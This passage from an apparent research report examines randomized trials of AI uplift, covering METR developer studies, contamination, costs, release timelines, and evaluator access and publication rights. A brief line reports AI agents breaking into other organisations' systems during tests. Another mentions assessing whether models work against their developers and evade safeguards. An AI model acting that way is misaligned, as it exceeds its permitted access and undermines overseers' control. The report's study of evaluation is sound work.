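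TFD then assumed that half of the tasks and developers were missing, and that the missing ones resembled those with the largest effects in the data. This gave a saving of about 20%. TFD chose these values to lean towards a large effect, but 20% isn't an upper limit. If developers withheld jobs that AI cuts from 20 hours to two, the missing savings could be far larger than any in the sample.

Agents also made time hard to measure. Suppose a developer spends 10 minutes instructing an agent and checking its work, and spends the 50 minutes in between on something else. If the task would have taken an hour by hand, AI saved either 83% of the time or none of it, depending on whether those 50 minutes count. Researchers could record only active minutes, but that ignores how switching between tasks slows the developer down. They could instead measure everything a developer finishes in a week, but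 that brings back the problem that AI can inflate output.

METR has proposed several other designs, each with a cost of its own:

- Shorter and more intensive experiments at higher pay should reduce refusals. But control arms get more expensive as AI improves. At $50 an hour, a job that takes 20 hours by hand and two with AI costs $1,000 in one arm and $100 in the other.
- Giving everyone the same fixed tasks stops developers from withholding any. It also gives up the main strength of the first trial, which was that people did their own work on code they knew.
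- Randomising developers instead of tasks, so that each person works entirely with AI or entirely without it, removes the temptation to sort tasks. METR expects more people to refuse, since a developer in the control arm would lose AI altogether.

Randomising developers would also reduce statistical power, because one person's tasks tend to resemble each other. With *m* tasks per person and a correlation of ρ between them, the variance of the estimate grows by a factor of about 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ. The follow-up had about 14 tasks per developer. If ρ were 0.1, the factor would be 2.3, and 800 tasks would give about as much precision as 350 independent ones.

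### METR's work since February 2026

METR (2026) next surveyed 349 technical workers, between February and April 2026, about how much AI had changed their work. The median respondent reported working three times as fast. The medians were lower, from 1.4 to 2 times, on three questions about the value of their work, which METR considers more important than speed.

Working three times as fast means taking two-thirds less time, whereas the follow-up trial found savings of 18% and 4%. The two groups did different work, so the figures needn't match. But the survey also has a participation problem, because only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded. METR's first trial also showed that developers can overestimate the time AI saves them by about 40 percentage points. METR looked closely at seven respondents who claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It could inspect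 the public output of two of them, and concluded that both had overstated their gains.

The median survey respondent said they would give up 29% of their salary to keep AI for a month. METR considers this weak evidence, partly because the question was hypothetical, and suggests that a future survey could actually take AI away from some respondents. This would make people think harder about their answers and create a small control arm of people who had agreed to a price, though METR would have to pay them that price.

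Other researchers have used records of software production. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, started from Anthropic's report that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. He concluded that coding agents had more than doubled the output of an Anthropic researcher, if a line of code was worth as much as before. Some of his colleagues disagree. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) suggests caution in treating code as output. It compared 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times and found that output rose less than coding productivity. After firms adopted agents, reviewing code took longer and more of it needed revision.

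Comparing firms in this way does not require anyone to give up AI. But firms choose when to adopt it, so if a firm adopts agents while it is already speeding up for other reasons, the agents could look more effective than they are.

METR later examined Anthropic's own work in depth. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, reports METR's estimate that AI capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up its own development.) METR attributed most of the acceleration, with some uncertainty, to AI doing AI research. This approach addresses the question that the developer trials were meant to inform, and it doesn't require anyone to work without AI. But it compares two periods, so the researchers have to use argument rather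 than random assignment to separate AI's contribution from everything else that changed. Outsiders can't fully check that argument because Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks.

### What the control arm should go without

Even when people agree to work without AI, researchers have to decide what "without AI" means. The specialists whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed described control arms with basic internet search, with other software and with access to human experts. One pointed out that programmers had automatic code completion long before AI assistants, so any estimate of an assistant's effect is relative to some earlier tool.

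METR's first trial let developers working without AI use search engines, some of which use AI internally. The wet-lab trial described earlier blocked AI summaries in search results. Suppose that 10% of people can do a task using ordinary web pages, 15% can do it using search with AI summaries, and 30% can do it with a chatbot. The chatbot's uplift is 20 percentage points over ordinary web pages and 15 over search with AI summaries. The first figure is closer to the total effect of generative AI, while the second better estimates the effect of a company withdrawing its chatbot if search stayed the same.

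The second comparison can hide a large cumulative increase if researchers keep updating the baseline. If each year's model raises the success rate by five percentage points over the previous year's tools, five annual trials would each show a modest uplift, while the success rate would rise by 25 points in total. One of the specialists called this a "boiling frog" problem.

Researchers can avoid this problem by running two control arms, one with current everyday tools and one with a fixed set of older ones. The extra arm makes the results less precise, and the older tools get harder to provide as companies build AI into more products. The interviewees also suggested standard control conditions for common settings, such as academic research. These would make trials easier to compare, but a standard set of tools may not suit a particular decision and will need regular revision.

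### Contamination and spillover

Contamination means that people in the control arm use AI anyway. One interviewee expected much more cheating than in drug trials, especially where the control arm has the internet. If a fraction *c* of the control arm secretly uses AI and benefits from it as much as the AI arm does, the measured gain is

$$\text{measured gain} = (1-c)\,(p_A - p_C)$$

where *p*<sub>A</sub> and *p*<sub>C</sub> are the true success rates with and without AI. Suppose AI raises success from 10% to 30% and a fifth of the control arm uses it. The control arm's success rate is then 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 30% = 14%, and the measured gain falls from 20 points to 16.

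Losing four points of the difference between the arms reduces a trial's power more than one might expect. Under the sample-size formula used for the wet-lab trial, detecting a rise from 14% to 30% takes about 111 people per arm, compared with about 64 for a rise from 10% to 30%.

Contamination of this kind shrinks the difference between the arms but doesn't reverse it, so it can't explain why the control arm did slightly better on the main outcome of the wet-lab trial. It could, however, have hidden part of a small benefit on other tasks.

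If researchers know how many people cheated, they can divide the measured gain by 1 − *c*, which here gives 16 / 0.8 = 20 points. Paskov and colleagues report a suggestion to offer an "amnesty" after the study, in which participants can admit to using AI without a penalty. An amnesty costs almost nothing, but it relies on participants being honest. If only half of the cheats confess, the corrected gain is 16 / 0.9, or about 18 points.

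Excluding participants who broke the rules by using AI can bias the comparison, just as excluding those who leave early can, because the rule-breakers may have been the ones struggling most. Researchers should therefore report any analysis that excludes them alongside the analysis of everyone, as the wet-lab trial did.

It is better to prevent people in the control arm from using AI, and the interviewees suggested monitoring, blocking AI sites on the network and handing out restricted laptops. All of these work best in a supervised room. A study that follows people at home or at work for months is more realistic, but gives the control arm far more chances to use AI. Paying a bonus for success involves a similar trade-off, because it also rewards people in the control arm for cheating.

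Spillover happens when a participant with AI passes on what she has learned to one without it. It is harder to detect because nobody has to break a rule. Researchers can recruit people who don't know each other, which rules out most classrooms and offices. They can also run the two arms at different times, but then any change between sessions, including in the AI tools available, affects only one arm.

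### Models that change without notice

An interviewee working on a cybersecurity trial said that the public models could run code and install programming tools when the team was designing the study, but that what was nominally the same model later began to refuse more requests. The team no longer had access to the earlier version. A developer can also alter the safety filters or hidden instructions around a model without changing its name.

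If an update reaches everyone in the AI arm at once, the comparison between the arms is still fair, but the result is an average over different treatments. Suppose a model raises success by 5 points before an update and by 20 points after it, and a third of the tasks come after the update. The measured gain will be 10 points, which is too high for the old version and too low for the new one. If the company updates some accounts earlier than others, two people in the same arm may be using different systems on the same day.

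The cleanest way to keep the model from changing during a trial is to use a fixed snapshot of it, but outside researchers can't get one without the developer's help. They could instead run an open model on their own computers, though it may be weaker than the leading products. A frozen model also becomes less typical of what people use the longer the trial lasts.

Teams that have to use a live product can still record version numbers and ask the model the same short set of questions every morning. A sudden change in the answers would warn them of an update, and they could compare results before and after it. The daily test takes little effort, but it would miss changes in anything the questions don't cover, and splitting the data by date leaves fewer people in each comparison.

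### Changing skill with AI

Participants change as well. An interviewee at an AI company expected a person who had never used generative AI to gain little from it, but thought the same person might succeed after six months of practice. A trial of beginners can therefore be accurate when it is run but become misleading while the model is still in use.

METR's first trial shows how hard it is to measure the effect of practice. Almost all of the developers had used chatbots, but only 44% had used Cursor, the AI code editor most of them worked with in the trial, before it began. Developers with and without Cursor experience slowed down by similar amounts, and leaving out each developer's first tasks with AI made little difference. The exception seemed to be the one developer with more than 50 hours of Cursor experience, who was about 25% faster with AI. After the paper appeared, a second developer,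 who had slowed down, reported more than 100 hours of experience before the trial. Becker and colleagues write that the estimated benefit for developers with more than 50 hours fell to roughly zero when both were included.

Skill can also change in the control arm. Becker and colleagues note that people who rely on AI may get worse at working without it. The gap between the arms would then widen even if AI did not improve, and the trial's measure of uplift would include the lost skill. Recruiting people who still work without AI avoids this, but such people are becoming less common in programming and may differ from their colleagues in other ways.

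Researchers can train everyone before randomly assigning them, as the wet-lab team did, or measure skill with AI beforehand and randomise separately within each skill level. Training makes the participants less like untrained users. Randomising within skill levels balances the arms and has few drawbacks. But to learn whether skilled users gain more, researchers need enough people at each level, and METR's trial had one or two at the top level.

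### Expectations that researchers cannot hide

Participants know whether they have AI, and those who expect a lot from it may keep trying for longer. Paskov and colleagues point out that whether this counts as an error depends on the question. Real users have the same enthusiasm, so a trial of what happens when people get a chatbot should include its effect, while a trial of how good the model's advice is should try to remove it.

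In METR's first trial, the developers' optimism about AI may have biased the result against it by leading them to keep using it on tasks where it slowed them down. They were free to ignore it, so if they had judged its value correctly, being allowed to use it should have slowed them very little. Several also said that being in an experiment had sometimes made them overuse AI. The slowdown among those who reported using AI normally was not clearly different from that among the others, but the groups were too small for a firm conclusion.

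Asking participants what they expect before assignment helps a little, because analysts can then check whether optimists show larger effects. But the analysts can't tell whether optimism caused those effects, since people may be optimistic because AI suits their work. Blinding the people who score the results, as the wet-lab team did, doesn't affect how hard participants try.

A stronger remedy is to give the control arm an older or weaker model and not tell participants which model they have. Participants in both arms then start with similar expectations, and people who refuse to work without AI may agree to take part. But the trial then measures the advantage of one model over another, so if both would help a novice equally, it will show no difference, even if the help is substantial. Participants may also guess which model they have after a few poor answers, so researchers should ask them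 at the end which one they think they used.

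## Release schedules, costs and commercial incentives

A trial that avoids all of these problems can still produce results too late to affect the decision that prompted it. Developers release models on commercial schedules, which leave much less time than the wet-lab trial took. They could wait for the evidence, but waiting is expensive. They also control much of what outside researchers need to produce that evidence.

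### Two calendars

The table sets the wet-lab trial beside a typical model release.

| | Step | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Wet-lab trial | Setting up and running it, with a team of four | More than a year |
| | Laboratory sessions | Eight weeks (26 June to 22 August 2025) |
| | Last session to dated paper | 180 days |
| Model release | End of training to planned release | Days or a few weeks |
| | Median time as the most capable model | About seven weeks |

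The estimate of days or a few weeks comes from Righetti's post for METR. The seven-week figure comes from Epoch AI, a research group that combines benchmark scores into one index of capability. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, GPT-4 led that index for about a year, until Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. The lead has changed hands 17 times since then, and no later model has held it for longer than just over three months.

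If a trial starts on the day its model takes the lead, and each leading model stays ahead for seven weeks, another model takes over before the final week of sessions. The lead has changed four times by the time the paper appears, 34 weeks after the first session.

Trials are less out of date than this suggests, because people keep using a model after a more capable one is released. A late result can also serve as a baseline for later trials. The delay does more harm when someone has to decide whether to release a particular model, or with which safeguards, months before the evidence about that model will exist.

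Righetti thinks later trials could be quicker without losing rigour, because his team spent much of its time on work that others can now copy, such as designing and piloting laboratory tasks. The sessions are harder to shorten. A three-week version of the trial would have 15 sessions. A participant who struggled with measuring liquids could spend ten of them on that task before moving on, and the RNA task, which opened at session 23, would never open. Few people completed the core tasks in eight weeks and fewer would in three, so the trial would need more participants to detect the same relative effect.

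The 180 days may also overstate how long developers waited for the result. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind may well have heard it before the public did. Hong and colleagues thank staff at all three companies for helping to design and run the trial, and one of its funders was an industry body with a seat on the advisory board.

### Time for testing before release

There is little public evidence on how long testers get. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for what developers should disclose about their safety tests. One item is how long the relevant teams had to consider the results before release. The paper includes it because, according to press reports, teams had only a few hours or days before some past releases. Nobody seems to have measured how common this is.

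The standard comes with invented examples of good reporting. In the example for this item, a developer finishes its tests on 23 December, its team discusses the results for two weeks in January, and the company releases the model on 25 January. So even an example written to show good practice leaves less than five weeks between the last test and the release. An eight-week trial would have to start on an earlier version of the model, and someone would have to argue that the final version was similar enough for the results to apply.

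Trials are also difficult to fit into repeated testing before a release. Patricia Paskov, who led the RAND interviews and now works on standards at the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, says in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that evaluations can inform a cycle of testing, fixing and testing again before a release decision. A developer can rerun a benchmark after every fix, but two rounds of a wet-lab trial would take 16 weeks of sessions, plus the time to analyse the second.

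Amazon nevertheless ran its planning trial on an unreleased model and changed the model because of the result. This is good evidence that commercial schedules do not rule out trials altogether. But each participant worked for only one or two days, and on paper. Fitting trials into a release schedule is mainly a problem for long practical tasks, where benchmark scores also seem to be the poorest guide to what novices can do. A developer that runs only the trials that fit its schedule will tend to leave those tasks out.

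### What a trial costs

The wet-lab trial cost $1.9 million. Righetti compares this with two biology benchmarks, estimating that the Virology Capabilities Test cost $0.4 million and LAB-Bench cost $2.9 million. He concludes that cost is less of a barrier than people assume.

The trial cost about $12,400 for each of its 153 participants, or $84 for every hour a participant spent in the laboratory. It cost nearly five times as much as the cheaper benchmark and about two-thirds as much as the more expensive one.

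The main objection is that a developer can reuse a benchmark, while a trial needs new people. One researcher told Paskov and colleagues that reviewers ask why a study didn't try some other model, as if the study were a benchmark that could be rerun. Righetti replies that models now beat most benchmarks within months, after which a high score no longer helps to rule out a risk. A $2.9 million benchmark costs $290,000 per model if it stays informative for ten models, but $1.45 million per model, close to the price of the trial, if it stays informative for two.

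He also says that most of a trial's costs are fixed and that adding another model is easy once the participants are there. This is true if the new model is added to those that everyone in the AI arm can choose from, as GPT-5 was in August 2025. But researchers can't tell from such a trial which model helped. Comparing two models requires an arm for each, and therefore more participants.

The larger problem is that the $1.9 million trial had too little statistical power. Detecting an AI that doubles a novice's odds of success would have taken about 440 people per arm, or 880 in all. A trial of that size would cost about $11 million if costs rose in proportion to the number of participants, or about $6.4 million if half of the original cost were fixed. Both estimates assume that a laboratory could be found for that many people.

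Even the larger trial, at $11 million, would cost little compared with what companies expect to spend on AI safety. Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years, according to the Tom's Guide article *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. If each company spent $1 billion evenly over that period, the trial would take about 5.5% of one company's $200 million annual spending.

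Most outside evaluators, however, are small non-profits. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, says in CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) that "the problem, as always, is money", because nobody has settled who will pay for their work. He is talking about evaluation in general, and the companies being tested hold much of the money, so he and Righetti do not flatly contradict each other.

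### The shortage of people

Righetti blames a shortage of skilled staff, above all people who are good at operations. The trial's logistics may explain why. The team had to keep the two arms apart for 39 sessions and handle DNA samples, which participants could submit every day. A sequencing company returned the results within 24 hours. An ethics board had to approve the protocol and every amendment, and a separate committee of three, who didn't know which arm anyone was in, had to decide who had attended enough sessions to count. A mistake in any of this could have unblinded the trial or made a result unusable.

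Some of the skills these trials require are also new. Righetti mentions training novices to get good answers from unfamiliar models and searching hundreds of pages of conversations for wrong advice. Economists run many trials of AI, but few economists have done either in a biology laboratory.

Righetti is not neutral, since he helped run the trial and the same post announces that Active Site is hiring. But his explanation is plausible, and it would account for why nobody ran such a trial earlier even though the leading developers could easily have afforded one. It is also hard to separate from funding, because without steady funding a team may break up after each trial, and the next one then has to start with people who have never run one.

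### Who bears the cost of waiting

Neither the budget nor the staff is the largest cost to a developer that holds back a model until a trial is finished. Let *V* be the value of the evidence to one company, *C* the cost of the trial, *w* the number of weeks that the company waits for it, and *D* what each week of waiting costs. Acting alone, the company gains from the trial only if

$$V > C + wD$$

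Companies could share the cost of a trial, *C*. Suppose a trial costs $2 million and the evidence is worth $1 million to each of six companies. The evidence is worth $6 million in total, but no company would pay for the trial alone, because each could let a rival pay and then read the results. If they split the bill, each pays about $333,000 and comes out ahead. Righetti suggests that companies pool their contributions or that government AI safety institutes run the trials. Paskov and colleagues see a role for public and philanthropic money in work that no single organisation has a reason to pay for.

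Sharing the bill for a trial does not reduce *D*. If a new model would bring in an extra $100 million a month, waiting eight weeks costs about $184 million, nearly a hundred times the budget of the wet-lab trial. The company that waits bears the whole loss, while everyone can use the evidence. If its model would have led for seven weeks and its rivals keep to their own schedules, an eight-week delay also means the model never leads.

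The public loses less from a delay than the company does, because a customer who goes to a rival still gets a model. This is a reason to think that companies left to themselves will wait less than they should. However, losing the top place on a capability index does not necessarily mean losing revenue, since many customers stay with a product when a slightly better one appears. Some trials also require no delay, because researchers can study a model after its release if the developer can still tighten the safeguards.

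Developers also have commercial reasons to want evidence. Safeguards that block legitimate scientists annoy paying customers, so a trial that shows little uplift can save a company money. But a trial that shows substantial uplift leads to more safeguards or a later release. Companies therefore have more to gain from trials that they expect to show little uplift, and more reason to publish the ones that do. They don't always follow this incentive. Amazon published an unwelcome result, although it had fixed the problem by then.

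### Access and permission to publish

Outside researchers depend on developers for access to the models a misuse trial needs, and a company could refuse if it disliked the proposed trial. Researchers cannot study an unreleased model unless the company provides it, and they cannot turn off the safety classifiers on a commercial product. McCaslin and colleagues warn that testing a model only with safeguards in place can make it look less dangerous than it will be once somebody finds a way around those safeguards. The wet-lab trial used models without classifiers, presumably by arrangement with the three developers.

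Three of the 16 studies in the RAND interviews were not expected to be published, which could distort the published evidence considerably if their results differ systematically from the rest. For example, if four of the 16 trials had found uplift and three of those four stayed private, the published work would show one positive trial out of 13, or 8%, when the true share was 25%. Nobody outside knows what the three studies found, and some may have good security reasons for staying private. One researcher told Paskov and colleagues that a contract can guarantee the right to publish. Paskov and colleagues add that this depends on bargaining power, and a small non-profit that needs a company's model has little.

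Recent negotiations suggest that companies do use that power. Reuters reported in October 2026, in *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish because they feared leaking trade secrets. Anthropic then softened its position and gave six METR employees office space, company hardware and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams, except to customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may publicly question.

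Other evaluators have weaker rights. Anthropic is developing three tiers of access, and evaluators in the lowest need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, which helped to run *LLM Novice Uplift*, is in that tier for its review of the chemical and biological chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. So the evaluator with the most direct experience of biological uplift studies currently has less freedom to publish than METR. Anthropic says it will consider expanding SecureBio's rights after the review.

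Formal rights may also matter less if a company's staff are afraid to talk. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. CNBC reports that two of them believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Either way, the episode could make other employees more cautious about helping outsiders. Trial teams often need such help, for instance to find out whether a model has recently changed.

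### Industry money and its safeguards

The Frontier Model Forum, a body set up by leading AI developers, helped fund the wet-lab trial, along with the biosecurity grant-maker Sentinel Bio and the David and Lucile Packard Foundation. The main result was null, which suits those developers, so it is fair to ask how well the trial's design protected the result from industry influence.

From the first session onwards, pre-registration, blinded scoring and independent randomisation left a funder very little opportunity to produce a null result, and the analysis code is public.

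Decisions made before the trial are harder to protect. A designer can make the tasks too hard or the sessions too few, which drives success in both arms towards zero and almost guarantees a null result. Pre-registration would record those choices without correcting them. The funders were consulted on parts of the design but had no authority over it. The Frontier Model Forum and Sentinel Bio also each had one representative on the advisory board, which authorised publication.

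There is no sign that anyone biased the design. The planners chose a sample large enough to detect the uplift they expected, which someone seeking a null result would be unlikely to do. Even so, a stricter arrangement would bar funders from any body that decides whether to publish the results.

Payment for embedded evaluators is less settled. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* reports that Anthropic requires evaluators to be independent, so they should not, for example, hold its shares or receive funding from it. Yet Tom's Guide reports that Anthropic will pay directly for an evaluation by Accenture, with which it has run a joint business group since an agreement in December 2025. The two reports are hard to reconcile unless the condition does not cover payment for the evaluation itself, or applies only to some evaluators. A group of evaluators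 has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the company they assess. That seems a sensible minimum, because it is harder for a consultancy to stand up to a client over a report when much larger contracts depend on the same client.

### What model reports leave out

Most of what the public learns about a developer's tests comes from its model reports, the documents that accompany a release. STREAM, a reporting standard by McCaslin and colleagues, lists what these reports should disclose about chemical and biological benchmarks, including the number of questions, the model version tested, how people scored on the same test, and what result would have changed the developer's conclusion. STREAM grades only the reporting, so a poor test can score well if it is fully described.

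Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied the standard to three reports from spring 2025, chosen because they were among the most detailed available. The reports covered OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Of 23 criteria, at least one report fully met eight and at least one partly met another eight. No report met the other seven. Coverage of any single benchmark was less complete. OpenAI's report at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one benchmark and 8 of 22 for another. For any one benchmark, Anthropic's report met at most 11 of 23 criteria and Google DeepMind's at most 5 of 19.

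Gaps like these can change what a reader concludes. In OpenAI's report, o3 and the older o1 both scored 59% on a version of the Virology Capabilities Test in which the model picks one correct answer, which suggests no improvement. SecureBio, which developed the test, later ran both models on a harder version that requires every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% to o1's 35%. SecureBio published its recommendation to use the harder version only after OpenAI's report came out, so this was not concealment. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added scores from human experts, Gemini 2.5 Pro was ahead of the experts on three of six tests and plausibly level with them on the rest, though the experts had taken a harder version of one of the six.

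Three of the seven unmet criteria would matter just as much for a trial. None of the reports printed an example question from its benchmarks, fully described how testers had tried to get the best performance out of the model, or stated in advance what combination of results would have led to a higher risk rating. Anthropic published a threshold for each benchmark, but not how the benchmarks would combine into a verdict. A company that does not state this in advance can decide what its results mean after seeing them, which is the problem that pre-registration solves in a trial.

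Reed and colleagues suggest innocent reasons for some of the gaps. Publishing an example question could help an attacker, or the question could end up in training data and spoil the test. A description of how testers drew out a model's abilities could be commercially valuable. They recommend that a company show the full details to an independent third party, who would publicly confirm that the work was sound.

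All three of these researchers also helped to write STREAM, so they were grading the reports against their own standard, which did not exist when the companies wrote them. They did send their assessments to the companies for comment. Three reports from one spring are also weak evidence of practice in late 2026, and Reed and colleagues have the impression that reporting has improved over time.

Neither the standard nor the comparison covers uplift trials, except for preliminary guidance in an appendix to STREAM. There is little reason to expect companies to report trials more fully than benchmarks. McCaslin and colleagues cite Anthropic's 2025 trial of bioweapons planning as a test that could be valuable but has limited worth if outsiders can't examine its method. They also say the drug company Merck obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years. Drug companies must run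 trials before they can sell a medicine, so a legal duty to run trials is not enough if the company also controls what others learn from them.

### Pauses, staged releases and embedded evaluators

Developers can change their release schedules. In 2026, they paused some training and held back some models after AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' systems during tests. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, publicly called for a slower pace. In principle, companies could also pause to run a trial.

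A pause of this kind is of little use to researchers who want to run a trial. It starts without warning, and a trial can't begin until the tasks, ethics approval and participants are ready. A team starting from nothing would probably still be recruiting when training resumed. The pauses were also responses to agents that acted without a user, which a trial of what people do with AI would not have tested. They are better evidence of how developers behave after an alarming incident than of whether they would wait for an answer to an open question.

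A staged release is more useful. If a company gives a model to a limited group some months before everyone else, researchers can use those months to run a trial, and the company gives up only part of its revenue in the meantime, so *D* in the formula above falls. A researcher told Paskov and colleagues that companies often have to release in stages anyway because they can't serve everyone at once. This helps a misuse trial only if its researchers are in the first group and can use the model without classifiers, which again requires the developer's agreement.

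The pledges to embed outside evaluators do the most to address the problem of time. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo will have six people inside the company for four months, twice as long as the wet-lab trial's sessions lasted, and will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from conversations with staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

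In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomes the choice of groups but argues that the agreements fall short of the employee-like access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. OpenAI presents the agreements as fulfilling a different commitment, the voluntary accord that it and five other companies signed at the White House later that month.

For uplift trials, what evaluators study matters more than how much access they have. OpenAI's first assessments concern whether its models might work against their developers and whether safeguards would catch them. Evaluators can study these questions about the model with training records and repeated runs. Measuring uplift would require a different team, with participants, a laboratory and an ethics board. An embedded evaluator could still help that team a good deal by getting it an unreleased model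 early or by confirming that the trial used the same version the company later sold.

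## Proposals for getting trial evidence sooner

Early access to a model shortens only the wait before a trial begins. The wet-lab trial also needed more than a year of preparation and eight weeks of sessions, and the paper came out 180 days after the last session. Trials in other fields are slow too. CGD examined 741 AI-related studies in economists' largest trial registry and found that researchers planned to spend an average of 11.3 months on each, long enough for more than three generations of models to appear.

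Different proposals would shorten different stages, and several are already routine in medicine.

| Proposal | Where the idea comes from | What it would shorten |
|---|---|---|
| Two trials a year, used to check benchmarks | AI researchers | The wait for a trial to start |
| Continuous trial | AI researchers, though medicine has a close equivalent | The wait for a trial to start |
| Shared control arm | Medicine | Recruitment |
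| Standing teams | AI researchers and medicine | Preparation |
| Results before the paper | Economics and medicine | The wait after the last session |
| Task libraries | AI researchers | Preparation |
| Fixed model snapshots | AI researchers | Nothing directly, but fewer trials go wrong |
| Interim analyses | Medicine | The trial itself |
| Phased roll-outs | Economics | Preparation and recruitment |
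| AI agents in pilot studies | AI researchers | Preparation |
| Surrogate measures | Medicine | The need for a trial of every model |

### Two trials a year

In his post for METR, Righetti sympathises with the view that nobody can run a long trial for every release. He proposes a series of trials on its own schedule, perhaps two a year at first. Companies would keep running benchmarks on every model, and each trial would test whether benchmark scores still predict what people can do with AI.

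Suppose a spring trial finds that a model scoring 60% on a biology benchmark gives little uplift. If a summer model scores 62%, the company might reasonably assume that it gives little uplift too. If an autumn model scores 85%, the spring trial is a poor guide to its uplift, which remains unknown until the next trial.

The plan would produce evidence regularly, but not quickly for any particular model. If a trial starts every 26 weeks, a model released at a random moment waits 13 weeks on average for the next one. Eight weeks of sessions bring the total to 21 weeks. If the paper takes 180 days after that, the result arrives 47 weeks after release on average, and 60 weeks at worst. Publishing within four weeks of the last session would cut these figures to 25 and 38 weeks.

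Righetti therefore says the release must be at least partly reversible. If a company keeps a model on its own servers and a later trial finds substantial uplift, it can still tighten the safeguards. A few months of higher risk may be tolerable if misuse is unlikely. He says the plan fails if the stakes are too high to accept between trials, if the gaps between trials are too long, or if nobody can undo the release. For example, a company that publishes its model's weights, the numbers needed to run it, cannot withdraw the copies people have downloaded.

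Even on a company's own servers, tighter safeguards affect only future use, so anyone who has already obtained a good plan still has it. The company also has to judge whether the risk is low enough to tolerate until the next trial, and its main evidence is the benchmarks that the trial is supposed to check. This problem is worst before the first trial, because later judgements can also draw on earlier trial results.

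Nobody has run such a series since Righetti proposed it in February 2026, although Active Site intends to repeat the wet-lab trial.

### A trial that stays open

In a footnote, Righetti suggests a "continuous" trial for periods when decision-makers need constant evidence. The laboratory would stay open, and researchers would recruit new participants as companies released new models.

Suppose the laboratory admits 20 people a week and assigns half to the newest model and half to the control arm. Each arm reaches 75 people after 7.5 weeks, and the last recruits finish eight weeks later. The sessions for a new model therefore end 15.5 weeks after its release, compared with an average of 21 weeks and a maximum of 34 under the twice-yearly plan. About 160 people would be working in the laboratory at any time, close to the 153 in the wet-lab trial.

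Over a year, 1,040 people would take part. At the wet-lab trial's cost of about $12,400 per participant, this would cost $12.9 million. Two trials of the original size would cost $3.8 million. Most of the extra money would pay for testing about seven models a year, each in its own trial arm.

Medical researchers call a similar design a platform trial. RECOVERY, a British trial of treatments for Covid-19, compared several drugs with usual care and added or dropped drugs as it went along. Within three months of enrolling the first patient, its investigators announced that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, reduced deaths among patients who needed oxygen or a ventilator. An uplift trial is unlikely to move that fast, because researchers have to find novices, train them and supervise them for eight weeks. RECOVERY's patients were already in hospital, and its main outcome was death within 28 days,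 which staff record anyway.

A continuous trial also has to account for changes in the control arm over time. Suppose 6% of control participants succeed in summer and 12% in autumn, because search engines have improved. If 15% of participants using a model in autumn succeed, the model has added three percentage points. Compared with a control group drawn equally from both seasons, it would appear to have added six. Researchers can avoid this error by using only controls who joined at the same time as the model's users, but the control arm then has to keep recruiting throughout the trial.

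### Several models and one control arm

Active Site offered models from three developers in a single AI arm. Separating their effects would have required an arm for each developer's models. With 75 people per arm, three separate trials would need 3 × 2 × 75 = 450 people. Sharing one control arm among the three AI arms would reduce the total to 4 × 75 = 300 without making any of the three comparisons with the control less precise.

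The total can fall a little further. Everyone in the control arm contributes to three comparisons, while someone in an AI arm contributes to one, so it pays to make the control arm larger. Write *n*<sub>A</sub> for the size of each AI arm and *n*<sub>C</sub> for the size of the control arm. If outcomes vary about equally in every arm, the precision of a comparison depends on the sum of 1/*n*<sub>A</sub> and 1/*n*<sub>C</sub>. Keeping that sum at its original value while making the total, 3*n*<sub>A</sub> + *n*<sub>C</sub>, as small as possible gives

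$$\frac{1}{n_A}+\frac{1}{n_C}=\frac{2}{75},\qquad n_C=\sqrt{3}\,n_A \quad\Rightarrow\quad n_A\approx 59,\; n_C\approx 102$$

That makes about 280 people in all. RECOVERY assigned about twice as many patients to usual care as to dexamethasone.

A single four-arm trial saves proportionally more money than people, because three separate trials need three sets of preparations. If half of the wet-lab trial's $1.9 million cost was fixed, three separate trials would cost about $5.6 million, and a single trial with four arms of 75 people would cost about $2.8 million. The time saved depends on the laboratory's capacity. A laboratory that can hold only 150 people would need 24 weeks to run three separate trials in succession, and 16 weeks to run the four-arm trial in two batches.

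If three models share a control arm and the control participants happen to be unusually weak, all three models will look more effective than they are. Even if none of the models has any effect, three one-sided tests at the 5% level have about a 12% chance of producing at least one false alarm, so researchers need a stricter threshold for each test.

The design is also poor at ranking the models against each other. Distinguishing a model that gives a 40% success rate from one that gives 30% would take about 386 people per arm, at the wet-lab trial's power and significance threshold. All the models also have to be available when the sessions start, which rivals' release dates may not allow.

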